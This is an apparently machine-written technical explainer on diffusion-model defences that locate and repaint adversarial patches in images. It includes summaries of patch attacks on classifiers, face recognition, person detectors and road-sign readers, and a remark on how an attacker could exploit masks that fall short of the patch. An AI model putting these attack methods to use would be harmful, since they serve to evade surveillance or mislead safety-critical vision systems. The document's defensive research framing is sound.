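# Diffusion models for detecting and removing adversarial patches from images

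## What adversarial patches are and how diffusion models remove noise

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of an image, designed to make an image-recognition model answer wrongly. It can be added digitally to an image file or printed as a sticker and captured by a camera. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into natural-looking images, and it can also remove noise that has been deliberately added to a real photograph. Since 2023, several research groups have used diffusion models to find and remove patches. Their defences process each image before it reaches the target model, the classifier or object detector under attack. Most work in two stages. Localisation produces a mask, a black-and-white map of the region that the defence takes to be the patch, and restoration fills that region with plausible content. *DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and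 colleagues, 2023) guides both stages with short text prompts, while *DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses no text prompts.

### The patch as an equation

Let x be the clean image, a grid of numbers with three colour values for each pixel, and let δ be a grid of the same size that holds the attacker's pattern. A third grid, A, contains only zeros and ones, with ones where the patch goes. The attacked image is

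x_adv = (1 − A) ⊙ x + A ⊙ δ

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Where A is 0 the second term vanishes and the original pixel stays. Where A is 1 the first term vanishes and the attacker's pixel takes its place. (The text of *DiffPAD* describes A as the mask of the region outside the patch, but the formula only works the other way round, and Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, give the same equation with the value 1 in the pasted area.) A defender receives x_adv and nothing else. Localisation is an attempt to recover A, and restoration is an attempt to guess the part of x that δ has overwritten. It has to be a guess, because nothing of the original survives under the patch.

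Most research on adversarial attacks has studied very slight changes to the whole image rather than patches. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) describe the usual limit in *Adversarial Patch*. The attacker may change every pixel, but no colour value by more than a small amount ε, so that a person won't notice. A patch leaves most pixels unchanged but can give the rest any value. Brown and colleagues argued that defences built for small changes might well fail against large local ones.

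The difference matters most in the physical world. To make a small, chosen change to every pixel, an attacker needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. Wei and colleagues point out that working vision systems scan objects directly, so an outsider can only change how the object looks. An attacker can do this with a sticker. Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier VGG16 labeled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed patch on the table, it labeled the image "toaster" with 99% confidence. They did not need to know the scene to make the patch, and they noted that anyone could share such a pattern online for others to print.

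Other researchers have applied the idea to systems whose errors have consequences. They have attacked face recognition with stickers on a hat and spectacle frames with a computed texture. They have also printed T-shirt patterns that keep the wearer from being detected by person detectors, which are used in automated surveillance. The standard example for driving is a road sign with graffiti-like stickers that make a classifier misread it. One group put a translucent patch on the camera lens instead, so that the system missed stop signs while still recognising other objects. Printing weakens an attack because colours shift and the viewing angle and light vary. Brown and colleagues' patch worked to some extent on a third-party phone app whose model they had not trained against, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

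### Four attacks

Kang and colleagues test their defence with four attacks, which differ in whether they search for δ, A, or both in the patch equation.

AdvP refers to the method of Brown and colleagues. The attacker pastes the pattern δ onto a random training image at a random position, size and angle, then adjusts it by gradient descent to raise the probability of a chosen class. Repeating this over many images produces a single pattern that works on almost any scene, but it has to be large. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) report in *LaVAN* that it must cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the conditions tested.

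LaVAN (localised and visible adversarial noise) uses a patch that covers only about 2% of the pixels, a 42 by 42 square in a 299 by 299 image, and does not overlap the main object. Training the patch raises the score of the target class and lowers the score of the class that the classifier would otherwise choose. Karmon and colleagues found that a patch made for one image and one position stopped working when they moved it by a single pixel, so they also trained patches over random images and positions. They did not attempt a physical attack.

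*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (Li and Ji, 2021) introduced GDPA, in which a neural network takes an image and produces both the patch's pattern and its coordinates in one pass. The attacker trains the network once against the target model. Li and Ji report that it then generates patches 40 to 50 times faster than step-by-step optimisation.

RHDE, the method of Wei and colleagues, keeps δ fixed. The attacker picks an ordinary decorative sticker and searches only for a position and angle at which it misleads the model. The search uses the labels and probabilities that the model returns and needs no access to its internals. It keeps a population of candidate placements, combines the better ones and drops the rest. This is efficient because successful placements tend to cluster. Among the faces that Wei and colleagues could attack, more than 96% had their successful positions grouped in one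 or a few areas. RHDE is difficult for any defence that looks for strange textures, because the sticker is a normal object and only its placement is unusual.

### Adding noise and taking it away

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes the form of diffusion model that these defences build on. The model has a forward process that follows a fixed formula and a reverse process that a neural network learns.

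The forward process starts from a clean image x_0 and runs for T steps, 1,000 in their experiments. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, and a small number β_t sets how much. There is no need to walk through the steps one at a time, because their combined effect has a closed form:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

Here ε is a grid of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β_s) over all steps s up to t. As t increases, ᾱ_t falls from close to 1 to close to 0. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the weight on the noise increases as the weight on the image decreases.

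How quickly this happens depends on the schedule, the list of β values. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the schedule for Stable Diffusion, the openly available text-to-image model that DIFFender uses: the square root of β_t rises evenly from √0.00085 to √0.012 over 1,000 steps. Multiplying the first 500 factors gives an ᾱ of about 0.28, so halfway through, the image has a weight of √0.28, or 0.53, and the noise has a weight of √0.72, or 0.85. The schedule of Ho and colleagues, in which β itself rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, adds noise much faster. At step 500, its ᾱ is about 0.08 and the weights are 0.28 and 0.96. Papers on these defences often quote a noise ratio, which is how far an image is taken along the forward process, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (the last step). At a ratio of 0.5, the image has nearly twice as much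 weight under Stable Diffusion's schedule as under Ho and colleagues', so the ratio means little without the schedule. Even a ratio of 1 doesn't always give pure noise. Lin and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion's last step still contains the image with a weight of 0.068.

The model learns a noise predictor, ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Each training iteration takes an image from the training set, picks a step t at random, mixes the image with random noise ε using the formula above, and has the network estimate ε from the mixture. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. Training doesn't involve attacks, but to separate noise from image, the network has to learn what images normally look like, and the defences use that knowledge.

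Once there is an estimate of the noise, one can solve the forward formula for the clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

This is the one-step prediction. Substituting the definition of x_t shows how it goes wrong:

x̂_0 − x_0 = √((1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t) · (ε − ε_θ(x_t, t))

The error in the predicted clean image x̂_0 at each position is the error in the noise estimate there, multiplied by a factor that grows with t. At step 500 the factor is about 1.6 in Stable Diffusion and 3.4 under the schedule of Ho and colleagues. If the predictor estimates the noise badly in some region because that region resembles nothing in the training data, x̂_0 will be wrong in the same region. DIFFender locates patches by comparing pairs of these x̂_0 predictions.

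One-step predictions are blurry because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and a network that minimises squared error does best by predicting their average. Lin and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a perfectly trained network given pure noise and no text prompt would always return the mean of its training set.

The reverse process gets sharp images by moving slowly. With α_t = 1 − β_t, each step computes

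x_{t−1} = (x_t − (β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t)) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + σ_t z

which takes away a small part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh random noise z, with its size set by σ_t. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image. Starting from pure noise, this generates a new picture. Starting from a photograph at some intermediate noise ratio, it returns a variant of that photograph, and using it to wash an attack out of a whole image goes by the name of purification. The fresh noise makes every run come out a little differently. The price is time, because the full procedure calls the network once per step where the one-step prediction calls it once in all. Later sampling methods get by with 25 or 50 steps.

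### Compressed images and text prompts

Even 50 passes over every pixel of a large image take a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduce it by running diffusion on a compressed version of the image. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an image into a much smaller grid, called the latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. The diffusion model then adds and removes noise only in the latent. All the formulas above still apply, with the latent in place of the image.

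Stable Diffusion is a model of this type. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and stores four numbers per cell, so a 512×512 image becomes a 64×64 grid. This reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384. Each cell represents roughly 8×8 pixels, which limits how precisely a defence that makes comparisons on the grid can trace a patch's outline. A square patch that covers 5% of the image is about 14 cells wide, but one that covers 0.5% is only four or five. The autoencoder is also lossy, according to the model card, so encoding and decoding an image changes it slightly even when nobody has attacked it.

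A separate network, the text encoder of the image-and-text model CLIP, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. Cross-attention layers inside the noise predictor let each position in the image grid draw on those vectors. The position's features form a query, each text vector supplies a key and a value, and the position receives a mixture of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The predictor thus becomes ε_θ(z_t, t, c), where z_t is the noisy latent and c is the encoded text, so changing the prompt changes the noise estimate for the same noisy latent. Because cross-attention takes vectors as input, not words, the vectors can be optimised directly without finding a wording that produces them.

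### Earlier ways to find and remove a patch

Finding a patch and neutralising it is an older idea than diffusion-based defence, and three earlier methods serve as the usual baselines.

*Segment and Complete* (2021) introduces SAC, which trains a segmentation network on attacked images to mark patch pixels, then trains it further against attacks on the network itself. A second algorithm completes the marked shape. The completed mask is guaranteed to cover the whole patch only if the network's output differs from the true mask by no more than a set number of pixels. SAC was designed for object detectors, but other researchers now test it on classifiers too.

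Jedi locates patches using entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the pixel values in a small window are, on the premise that adversarial patterns are denser in information than ordinary scenery. According to the pseudo-code in *SpaNN* (2025), Jedi computes an entropy map of the image and drops everything below a threshold derived from clean images. An autoencoder then fills out what remains into a patch-shaped region, which Jedi inpaints by generating new content from the surroundings. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average and recovers up to 94% of successful attacks. However, its premise does not fit the street sign attacks described in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), which use a single plain black or white sticker with almost no entropy inside it.

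*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) introduced local gradient smoothing, which damps regions of an image with strong gradients, meaning sharp changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. Noisy patches are full of such changes. The method leaves smooth regions mostly alone and does not repaint anything. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, say it only slightly reduces accuracy on clean images. Kang and colleagues found that it visibly suppresses the patch area but does not remove the patch.

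None of the three uses the target model to find the patch. Some other defences do, by computing which pixels most influence the model's answer and looking for the patch there. This may be unreliable, because when Karmon and colleagues traced which pixels would have to change to undo a LaVAN misclassification, the patch was often not the most prominent area, and in some cases it hardly showed up.

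### Clean and robust accuracy

Every evaluation reports clean accuracy and robust accuracy, both measured with the defence switched on. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the target model gets right, and it is used to measure how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model gets right. It is always specific to a particular attack, and it can be much lower under an adaptive attack, which is optimised against the defence itself.

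Kang and colleagues measure robust accuracy on 512 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using only images that the undefended classifier already gets right. Accuracy on clean images is therefore 100% without the defence, and any drop with the defence on is caused by the defence. With 512 images, a robust accuracy of 75% has a sampling uncertainty of nearly four points either way, so a gap of a point or two between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

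It also helps to know how accurate the model is under attack without a defence. At a patch size of 5%, the classifier Inception-v3 gets no images right under AdvP but still gets 64.8% right under GDPA. A defence that reaches 75% accuracy therefore adds 75 percentage points against AdvP but only about 10 against GDPA. Li and Ji, who invented GDPA, had reported that it fooled an ImageNet classifier 99.7% of the time with patches of the same size. The two set-ups differ, and Kang and colleagues remark only that GDPA may not be a strong attack. Whatever the cause, GDPA was far weaker in Kang and colleagues' tests than in Li and Ji's, which makes high robust accuracy against it easier to reach.

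## Finding the patch by comparing two denoised versions of the image

The simplest way to use a diffusion model against a patch is purification, which adds noise to the whole attacked image, denoises it and passes the result to the target model without first trying to find the patch. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of this kind, DiffPure, to counter attacks that change every pixel slightly. Kang and colleagues found that DiffPure fails against patches, and DIFFender's localisation stage came from studying how it fails.

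### Why purification leaves the patch in place

DiffPure uses the closed-form formula to add noise to the image in one step, up to a noise ratio t*, and then runs the reverse process back to zero. The target model needs no retraining, and the main parameter to choose is t*.

Nie and colleagues prove two theorems that bear on the choice. According to the first, adding noise never moves the distribution of attacked images further from the distribution of clean ones, and enough noise brings them as close together as one likes. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.) But noise removes the scene along with the attack, and the second theorem limits the damage. With high probability,

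‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here x̂ is the purified image, x is the clean original and a is the attacker's change to it. γ is half the total of β up to t*. C₁ grows with the number of colour values in the image, and C₂ comes from an assumed limit on the size of the network's output. With no noise, γ is 0 and the bound equals the size of the attack, and adding any noise raises the bound. The second theorem therefore covers only the harm noise does, and the first does not show how quickly the benefit grows as noise is added. Nie and colleagues argue that the best t* is an intermediate value, usually a small one, because the changes it has to remove are small. In one of their illustrations, a ratio of 0.3 cleans up pixel changes of up to 16/255 of the colour range. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the same trade-off.

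A rough calculation shows why patches are harder to hide. Under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, a ratio of 0.3 gives the image a weight of 0.63 and the noise a weight of 0.78. These models usually use a colour scale from −1 to 1, on which a change of 16/255 of the range is about 0.125. After weighting, that change is 0.08, about a tenth of the typical noise at a pixel. A patch can turn a black pixel white, a change of 2, or 1.26 after weighting, which is well above the noise. Its shapes also extend over many pixels, so the network can recover them by combining neighbouring pixels, as it does for any other object in the scene. Hiding the patch takes much more noise, which also hides the scene.

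Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, the extended journal version of *DIFFender*, illustrate this with four noise ratios. The patch survives at 0.15 and 0.5, while the overall structure of the scene breaks down at 0.7 and 0.9. If these ratios refer to Stable Diffusion's schedule, the original image has a weight of 0.91 at 0.15 and 0.53 at 0.5, but only 0.29 at 0.7 and 0.12 at 0.9. They conclude that no ratio both removes the patch and preserves the scene. They show no ratio between 0.5 and 0.7, so the illustration alone doesn't rule out a usable value there.

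### One defence, two very different scores

In tests by Wei, Kang and colleagues, the classifier Inception-v3 defended with DiffPure has a robust accuracy of 10.5% under AdvP and 15.2% under LaVAN. Fu and colleagues report about 74% under both attacks when DiffPure defends the classifier ConvNeXt. The table gives both sets of results and includes JPEG compression as a defence for comparison. Each cell lists accuracy in per cent on clean images, under AdvP and under LaVAN.

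| Tests by | Target model | Attack | No defence | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Kang and colleagues | Inception-v3 | adaptive | 100 / 0.0 / 8.2 | 48.8 / 0.4 / 15.2 | 65.2 / 10.5 / 15.2 |
| Wei, Kang and colleagues | Swin-S | adaptive | 100 / 1.6 / 3.5 | 85.2 / 0.8 / 5.9 | 74.6 / 18.4 / 26.2 |
| Fu and colleagues | ConvNeXt | fixed patch | 83.9 / 4.7 / 3.9 | 77.3 / 74.9 / 73.9 | 76.4 / 74.3 / 74.5 |
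| Fu and colleagues | Swin-V2 | fixed patch | 83.4 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 77.0 / 74.9 / 74.3 | 76.9 / 75.7 / 75.3 |

The main difference is what the attacker optimises against. The DIFFender tests use an adaptive attack. At each of 100 steps, the attacker runs the patched image through DiffPure and adjusts the patch based on the classifier's output for the purified image. The attack uses only an approximate gradient for the purification step, so an exact one might lower accuracy further. Fu and colleagues optimise their patches for 500 steps, but against the classifier alone, and apply the defence only after the patch is fixed.

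The JPEG results support this explanation. Compression cannot remove a patch, yet it raises ConvNeXt's accuracy from under 5% to about 74% when the patch is fixed. Against an adaptive AdvP patch, it leaves Inception-v3's accuracy at 0.4%. Fixed patches must therefore depend on fairly exact pixel values, much as Karmon and colleagues' patches stopped working when moved by one pixel. DiffPure also changes pixel values. In Fu and colleagues' purified images, the whole picture is slightly blurred but the pattern of the patch is still visible. So the two groups agree about what DiffPure does to the picture. Their scores differ because a surviving pattern is far more likely to mislead the classifier if the attacker prepared it for purification.

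The tests also differ in their images and classifiers. Wei, Kang and colleagues use only images that the undefended classifier gets right. Fu and colleagues use 1,000 ImageNet images, 16% of which ConvNeXt gets wrong before any attack. Including those images slightly lowers Fu and colleagues' figures, so it cannot explain why their figures are so much higher than Wei, Kang and colleagues'. The choice of classifier could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. With DiffPure, the closely related Swin-S and Swin-V2 have clean accuracies within three points of each other, but their accuracies under AdvP are 57 points apart.

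Putting one classifier through both kinds of test would settle the matter, but no classifier in the table went through both. Fu and colleagues list DiffPure's accuracy under adaptive attack on Inception-v3, but they took the numbers from the DIFFender paper, so the 10.5% rests on one group's measurement. The 74% is the better guide for a patch whose maker did not expect purification, and the 10.5% is better for an attacker who knows about the defence.

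DiffPure still helps against the attacks it was designed for, which change the whole image slightly. When Fu and colleagues tested three standard attacks of this kind, Inception-v3's accuracy was 64% to 66% with DiffPure and at most 14.3% without a defense.

### The patch comes back differently each time

While testing DiffPure, Kang and colleagues noticed that a noise ratio near 0.5 leaves the background almost unchanged. Inside the patch, however, the output matches neither the patch nor the scene behind it, and it changes from one run to the next. Subtracting one denoised version of an attacked image from another therefore gives the largest differences inside the patch. They named this adversarial anomaly perception, and they report a pronounced difference inside the patch in the ImageNet images they analysed.

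This is consistent with the finding that the patch survives at 0.5, probably because a patch has both coarse and fine structure. Large blotches of colour are strong enough to come through the noise, so something that looks like a patch always returns. The noise destroys the fine pattern, and the network has to replace it using what it has learned about natural images. That knowledge narrows the possibilities for fur or brickwork but is little help with an optimised pattern, so each run fills in different details in the patch.

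In their 2023 preprint, Kang and colleagues first subtracted the denoised image from the attacked image. This gives the reconstruction error, which DiffPAD later used in a method without text. The error includes any harmless detail that the diffusion model always smooths away, such as the texture of a lawn. Comparing two denoised versions avoids this because the detail is missing from both and cancels in the subtraction. However, this comparison detects only regions that the model reconstructs inconsistently, so it misses a patch that the model changes in the same way every time, even if the reconstruction is bad.

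### Why this might happen

Wei, Kang and colleagues suggest two likely causes. One is that optimised patches are far more complex than the noise in real photographs. The other is that ordinary stickers, though not complex, may be somewhere they don't belong, such as a cartoon figure on a forehead. In both cases, the diffusion model handles the patch badly because it is improbable under the distribution of natural images the model has learned.

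The diffusion model has no access to the target model, and the untuned method does not use the target model to make the mask, so the patch's ability to mislead that model can't be what causes the differences between the two denoised images. A harmless square with the same colours and textures would produce the same differences. Despite its name, adversarial anomaly perception detects anomalies of any kind, adversarial or not.

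One could test whether complexity alone makes the output unstable by pasting in harmless squares of the same size: random noise, a patch with its pixels shuffled and a crop of dense gravel. If gravel scored as high as a patch, the defence would also mark gravel in ordinary photographs. One could test the explanation from context by moving the same pixels to a different place, for instance by putting a sticker on a laptop lid and then on a face.

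The plain black or white stickers on street signs described in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* would be a good test of the two explanations. If complexity causes the difference between the two denoised versions, the difference should be small at these stickers, because a flat colour is as simple as an image region can be. It should be large if context is the cause, because a black rectangle is out of place in the middle of a stop sign.

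The existing results weakly favour complexity. With no text in the prompts, DIFFender raises Inception-v3's accuracy under AdvP from 0 to 76.4%. Under RHDE, which moves an ordinary sticker to a harmful position, accuracy rises only from 39.8% to 47.0%. This would be expected if a normal-looking sticker produced a weaker signal. But these accuracies are for the whole pipeline, and a sticker may also cover something the classifier needs that restoration can't recover. Comparing the difference maps would be a direct test.

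### From the image to the mask

DIFFender turns the observation into a mask in these steps:

1. Encode the attacked image and add noise to the latent at a ratio of 0.5.
2. Make a one-step prediction of the clean latent with a text prompt. A hand-written prompt can be the single word "adversarial".
3. Make a second one-step prediction with empty text.
4. Subtract one prediction from the other. The result is the difference map, with one value for each cell of the latent grid once the channels have been combined.
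5. Repeat this until there are three difference maps, and average them.
6. Mark every cell whose value exceeds a threshold θ.
7. Smooth the marked region with a Gaussian blur, then dilate it, which means expanding its edge outwards.

One-step prediction keeps the computation low, because three repeats with two predictions each need only six calls to the network. The blur in these predictions does little harm when locating a patch, though it would be a serious fault in a finished picture. Both predictions are blurry in the same way, so the blur mostly cancels. Wei, Kang and colleagues say that the differences between one-step predictions still show the effect. The method repeats the comparison three times because a single draw of noise can produce large differences in the background by chance.

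Smoothing and dilation deal with flaws in the thresholded map, and the finished mask may extend slightly past the patch. The extra margin helps restoration because any part of the patch left outside the mask would stay in the image and could influence both the repainting and the classifier. Background included by mistake is usually easy to repaint.

### The formula and its missing absolute value

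Let u_i be the prediction with the prompt in repeat i, and let v_i be the prediction with empty text. Kang and colleagues give the estimated mask as

M̂ = Binarize( (1/m) Σ (u_i − v_i) )

where the sum runs over the m = 3 repeats and Binarize returns 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. (In print the sum starts at i = 0 and ends at m, which would make four terms, presumably a slip.)

The difference in this formula has a sign, and that causes a problem. If the prediction in the patch jumps about at random, it goes up in one repeat and down in another, and averaging cancels the very instability that the method is looking for. Wei, Kang and colleagues print the same signed formula in the journal version, but their text describes a different calculation: they take absolute differences, sum them over the channels of the latent, then average and normalise. For cell j and channel c, that is

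D(j) = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_c |u_i(j, c) − v_i(j, c)|

and the mask is 1 wherever the normalised D(j) exceeds θ.

Suppose, for example, that the differences in one channel follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in the background and 3 in the patch. The signed average of three repeats is still centred on zero in both regions, so about half the patch cells have a negative average and no positive threshold can detect them. The average of the absolute values is about 0.8 in the background and 2.4 in the patch, so a threshold of 1.6 would classify most cells correctly. Summing over four channels separates the two regions further. Anyone implementing DIFFender from the printed formula alone would therefore get a much worse mask.

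The signed version would make sense only if the prompt moved the prediction in the same direction each time, so it matters whether the difference comes from the prompt or from the noise.

### How much the prompt contributes

The formulas for one-step prediction give part of the answer. Let k = √((1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t), the factor that multiplies errors in the noise estimate. Suppose first that both predictions start from the same noisy latent z_t, with c for the prompt and ∅ for empty text. Then

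u − v = k · (ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) − ε_θ(z_t, t, c))

The original latent and the true noise cancel out, so this difference map would show only where the prompt changes the network's estimate. The maps would still vary between runs, but no single map would contain that variation.

Now suppose that the two predictions start from different draws of noise, ε₁ and ε₂, which give the noisy latents z₁ and z₂. Then

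u − v = k · [ (ε₁ − ε_θ(z₁, t, c)) − (ε₂ − ε_θ(z₂, t, ∅)) ]

The original latent cancels again, leaving the difference between two estimation errors. This difference is large wherever the network estimates noise badly and inconsistently, with or without a prompt. This corresponds to adversarial anomaly perception.

Wei, Kang and colleagues leave it unclear whether the two predictions start from the same noisy image. They first say that both do, but later mention "each pair of noisy inputs". When they ran DIFFender with an empty prompt in place of the hand-written ones, Inception-v3 still reached 76.4% under AdvP and 66.8% under LaVAN. If both predictions had used the same noisy latent and the same empty text, they would have been identical, with no differences from which to make a mask. So at least in this version, the two predictions must have started from different noise.

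In the same experiment, using the prompts "adversarial" for localisation and "clean" for restoration raised accuracy to 77.9% under AdvP and 68.2% under LaVAN. A gain of about 1.5 points on 512 images is too small to be strong evidence, and clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.3%. Both prompts changed at once, so the figures don't isolate the effect on the mask.

The 2023 preprint by Kang and colleagues had shown a larger benefit. Hand-written prompts raised accuracy on Inception-v3 from 60.7% to 67.1% under AdvP and from 32.8% to 48.7% under LaVAN. On Swin-S, they raised accuracy under AdvP from 52.2% to 80.0%. Those tests used 256 images and different settings, with patches 50 pixels wide for AdvP and 30 for LaVAN. It is therefore unclear how much the word "adversarial" helps. The method can evidently find many patches without it, and prompts learned from attacked images help more than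 hand-written ones.

### A technique from image editing

The idea of comparing predictions under two texts comes from image editing, and the conference version of Kang and colleagues credits *DiffEdit* for it. *DiffEdit* (Couairon, Verbeek and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for changing a picture to match a new description while altering as little of it as possible. One example turns a bowl of fruits into a basket of fruits. The user doesn't mark where the bowl is, so the method computes a mask by contrasting the diffusion model's predictions under different prompts. According to *InstructEdit* (2023), DiffEdit takes the difference between the noise estimates under the two prompts and applies a threshold. Apart from the factor k and the sign, this is the first of the two equations above.

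The technique suits editing better than patch detection. "Bowl" and "basket" name visible things, and the two descriptions conflict only where the bowl is. "Adversarial" doesn't name anything visible, and a caption for a photograph of a patch would be unlikely to include it. This may be why the hand-written prompt adds so little in the later tests. Even in editing, the masks can be imprecise. *InstructEdit* reports better masks than DiffEdit's in a study that concentrates on edits to one part of an object or to particular objects among several, which are similar to the case of a patch stuck on an object.

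In DIFFender, the two denoised images differ both because of the text, as in DiffEdit, and because the patch is unstable under fresh noise. The experiment with empty prompts suggests that, before any prompt tuning, DIFFender locates the patch mainly through this instability.

### A worked example

In a 512×512-pixel image, a square patch that covers 5% of the area is about 114 pixels, or 14 latent cells, wide. Unless its edges line up with the grid, it fully covers 13 or 14 cells in each direction and touches 15 or 16. A patch that covers 0.5% of the image is 36 pixels, or four and a half cells, wide. It may fully cover as few as three cells in each direction while touching five, so only 9 of the 25 cells it touches contain nothing but patch. The other 16 mix patch and background, and their differences are likely to be weaker. If the image enters the encoder at 256×256 pixels instead, even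 the 5% patch is only about seven cells wide.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the last steps change one row of twelve cells. The patch covers cells 4 to 8 completely and cells 3 and 9 in part. The threshold is 2.0. Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the five cells centred on it (weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, divided by 16), and a second cut-off at 0.5 turns the result back into zeros and ones. Dilation then adds one cell at each end.

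| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged difference (invented) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Above 2.0? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After smoothing | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Above 0.5? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
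| After dilation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first threshold leaves a hole at cell 6, where the two predictions happened to agree, and marks cell 11, which is background. It also misses the partly covered cells at both ends. Smoothing fills the hole, because cell 6 has marked neighbours on both sides, and removes cell 11, which has none. Dilation adds the partly covered cells at the ends.

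Real masks won't always be this clean. Smoothing could leave two stray background cells that are next to each other, and it could erase a patch only two or three cells wide. Dilation also enlarges small masks by a larger proportion. Adding one cell on every side of a 15-cell square makes it 17 cells wide and increases its area by 28%, while doing the same to a 5-cell square makes it 7 cells wide and nearly doubles its area. The 7-cell mask still covers only 1.2% of the image, so the extra repainting is usually harmless unless the patch is next to something the classifier needs.

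The threshold is a compromise between missing parts of the patch and raising false alarms. In the invented row, lowering it to 1.3 would include cells 3, 6 and 9 from the start but keep the false alarm at cell 11. Raising it to 2.5 would drop cell 11 but leave the hole at cell 6. Kang and colleagues measured the same trade-off in their 2023 preprint. With θ at 2.0, their default, the version with learned prompts had a clean accuracy of 88.4% and a robust accuracy of 81.5% under AdvP on Inception-v3. At 1.5, robust accuracy rose to 86.1% and clean accuracy fell to 85.5%. At 2.5, robust accuracy fell and clean accuracy rose compared with the default.

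The threshold θ and the scaling of the difference map also affect whether a clean image passes through unchanged, since its whole map has to stay below θ. If a defence scaled every map to the same maximum value, some cell would exceed the threshold in every image, with or without a patch. Avoiding false detections matters for speed as well as accuracy, because Wei, Kang and colleagues propose running the slow restoration stage only when localisation has found a patch.

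## Repainting the patch region under a text prompt

DIFFender passes the patch mask and the attacked image to the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion, which generates new content for the masked region. A restoration prompt, either a hand-written word such as "clean" or a learned prompt, guides the result. Unlike localisation, restoration runs the full reverse process.

### How the mask and the image enter the network

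Ordinary Stable Diffusion gives its noise predictor four numbers per latent cell, and the inpainting version gives it nine. According to Hugging Face's model card, the five extra channels hold the encoded masked image (four) and the mask itself (one). The code of MMagic, an open-source library for generating and editing images, also treats nine channels as the default for inpainting. The pipeline works like this:

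1. Blank the marked pixels in the attacked image and encode the result as a latent.
2. Shrink the mask to the size of the latent grid.
3. Draw a latent of pure noise.
4. Stack the noisy latent, the mask and the encoded masked image, and have the network estimate the noise. Take one reverse step, and repeat until no noise is left.
5. Decode the final latent into an image.

Only the noisy latent changes during denoising. The other five channels stay fixed, so the network receives a noise-free version of the surroundings at every step.

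This version started from Stable Diffusion v1-2 and went through 595,000 steps of ordinary training, then 440,000 steps of inpainting training with synthetic masks. According to Replicate's copy of the model card, the weights on the five new channels started at zero. Those channels therefore had no effect at first, and the network behaved exactly like the text-to-image model. It learned to use them because information about the surroundings makes the noise in the hidden region easier to estimate.

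The patch equation shows why this arrangement suits a defence. It can be rewritten as x_adv = x + A ⊙ (δ − x), so with M̂ as the estimated mask, the masked image is

(1 − M̂) ⊙ x_adv = (1 − M̂) ⊙ x + (1 − M̂) ⊙ A ⊙ (δ − x)

The first term is the genuine surroundings, and the second is any part of the patch outside the mask. If the mask covers the whole patch, the second term is zero, and the attacker's pattern can affect the restored image only through the shape and position of the mask.

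This holds only if the starting latent has no trace of the patch either. Starting halfway through the sequence, from a noisy copy of the attacked image, would save time, but a patch survives a noise ratio of 0.5 and would reappear. Wei, Kang and colleagues therefore run the full sequence to remove the attack completely.

### Why the mask should be slightly too large

Suppose a 512×512 image contains a square patch 114 pixels wide, and the mask falls short of the patch's edge by one latent cell, or 8 pixels, on every side. The mask is then 98 pixels wide and leaves a frame containing 26% of the patch's pixels. The inpainting network treats this frame as part of the surroundings and may extend its colours and textures into the masked area.

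A leftover frame may still mislead the target model, even though the attacker optimised the patch as a whole. The frame covers 1.3% of the image, and a complete AdvP patch covering 1% cuts the undefended accuracy of Inception-v3 to 50.8%. An attacker who knew that the masks tended to be too small could optimise the outer edge of the patch to mislead the model on its own. A mask that is too large is safer, because it usually removes only an extra strip of background.

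### What the word "clean" contributes

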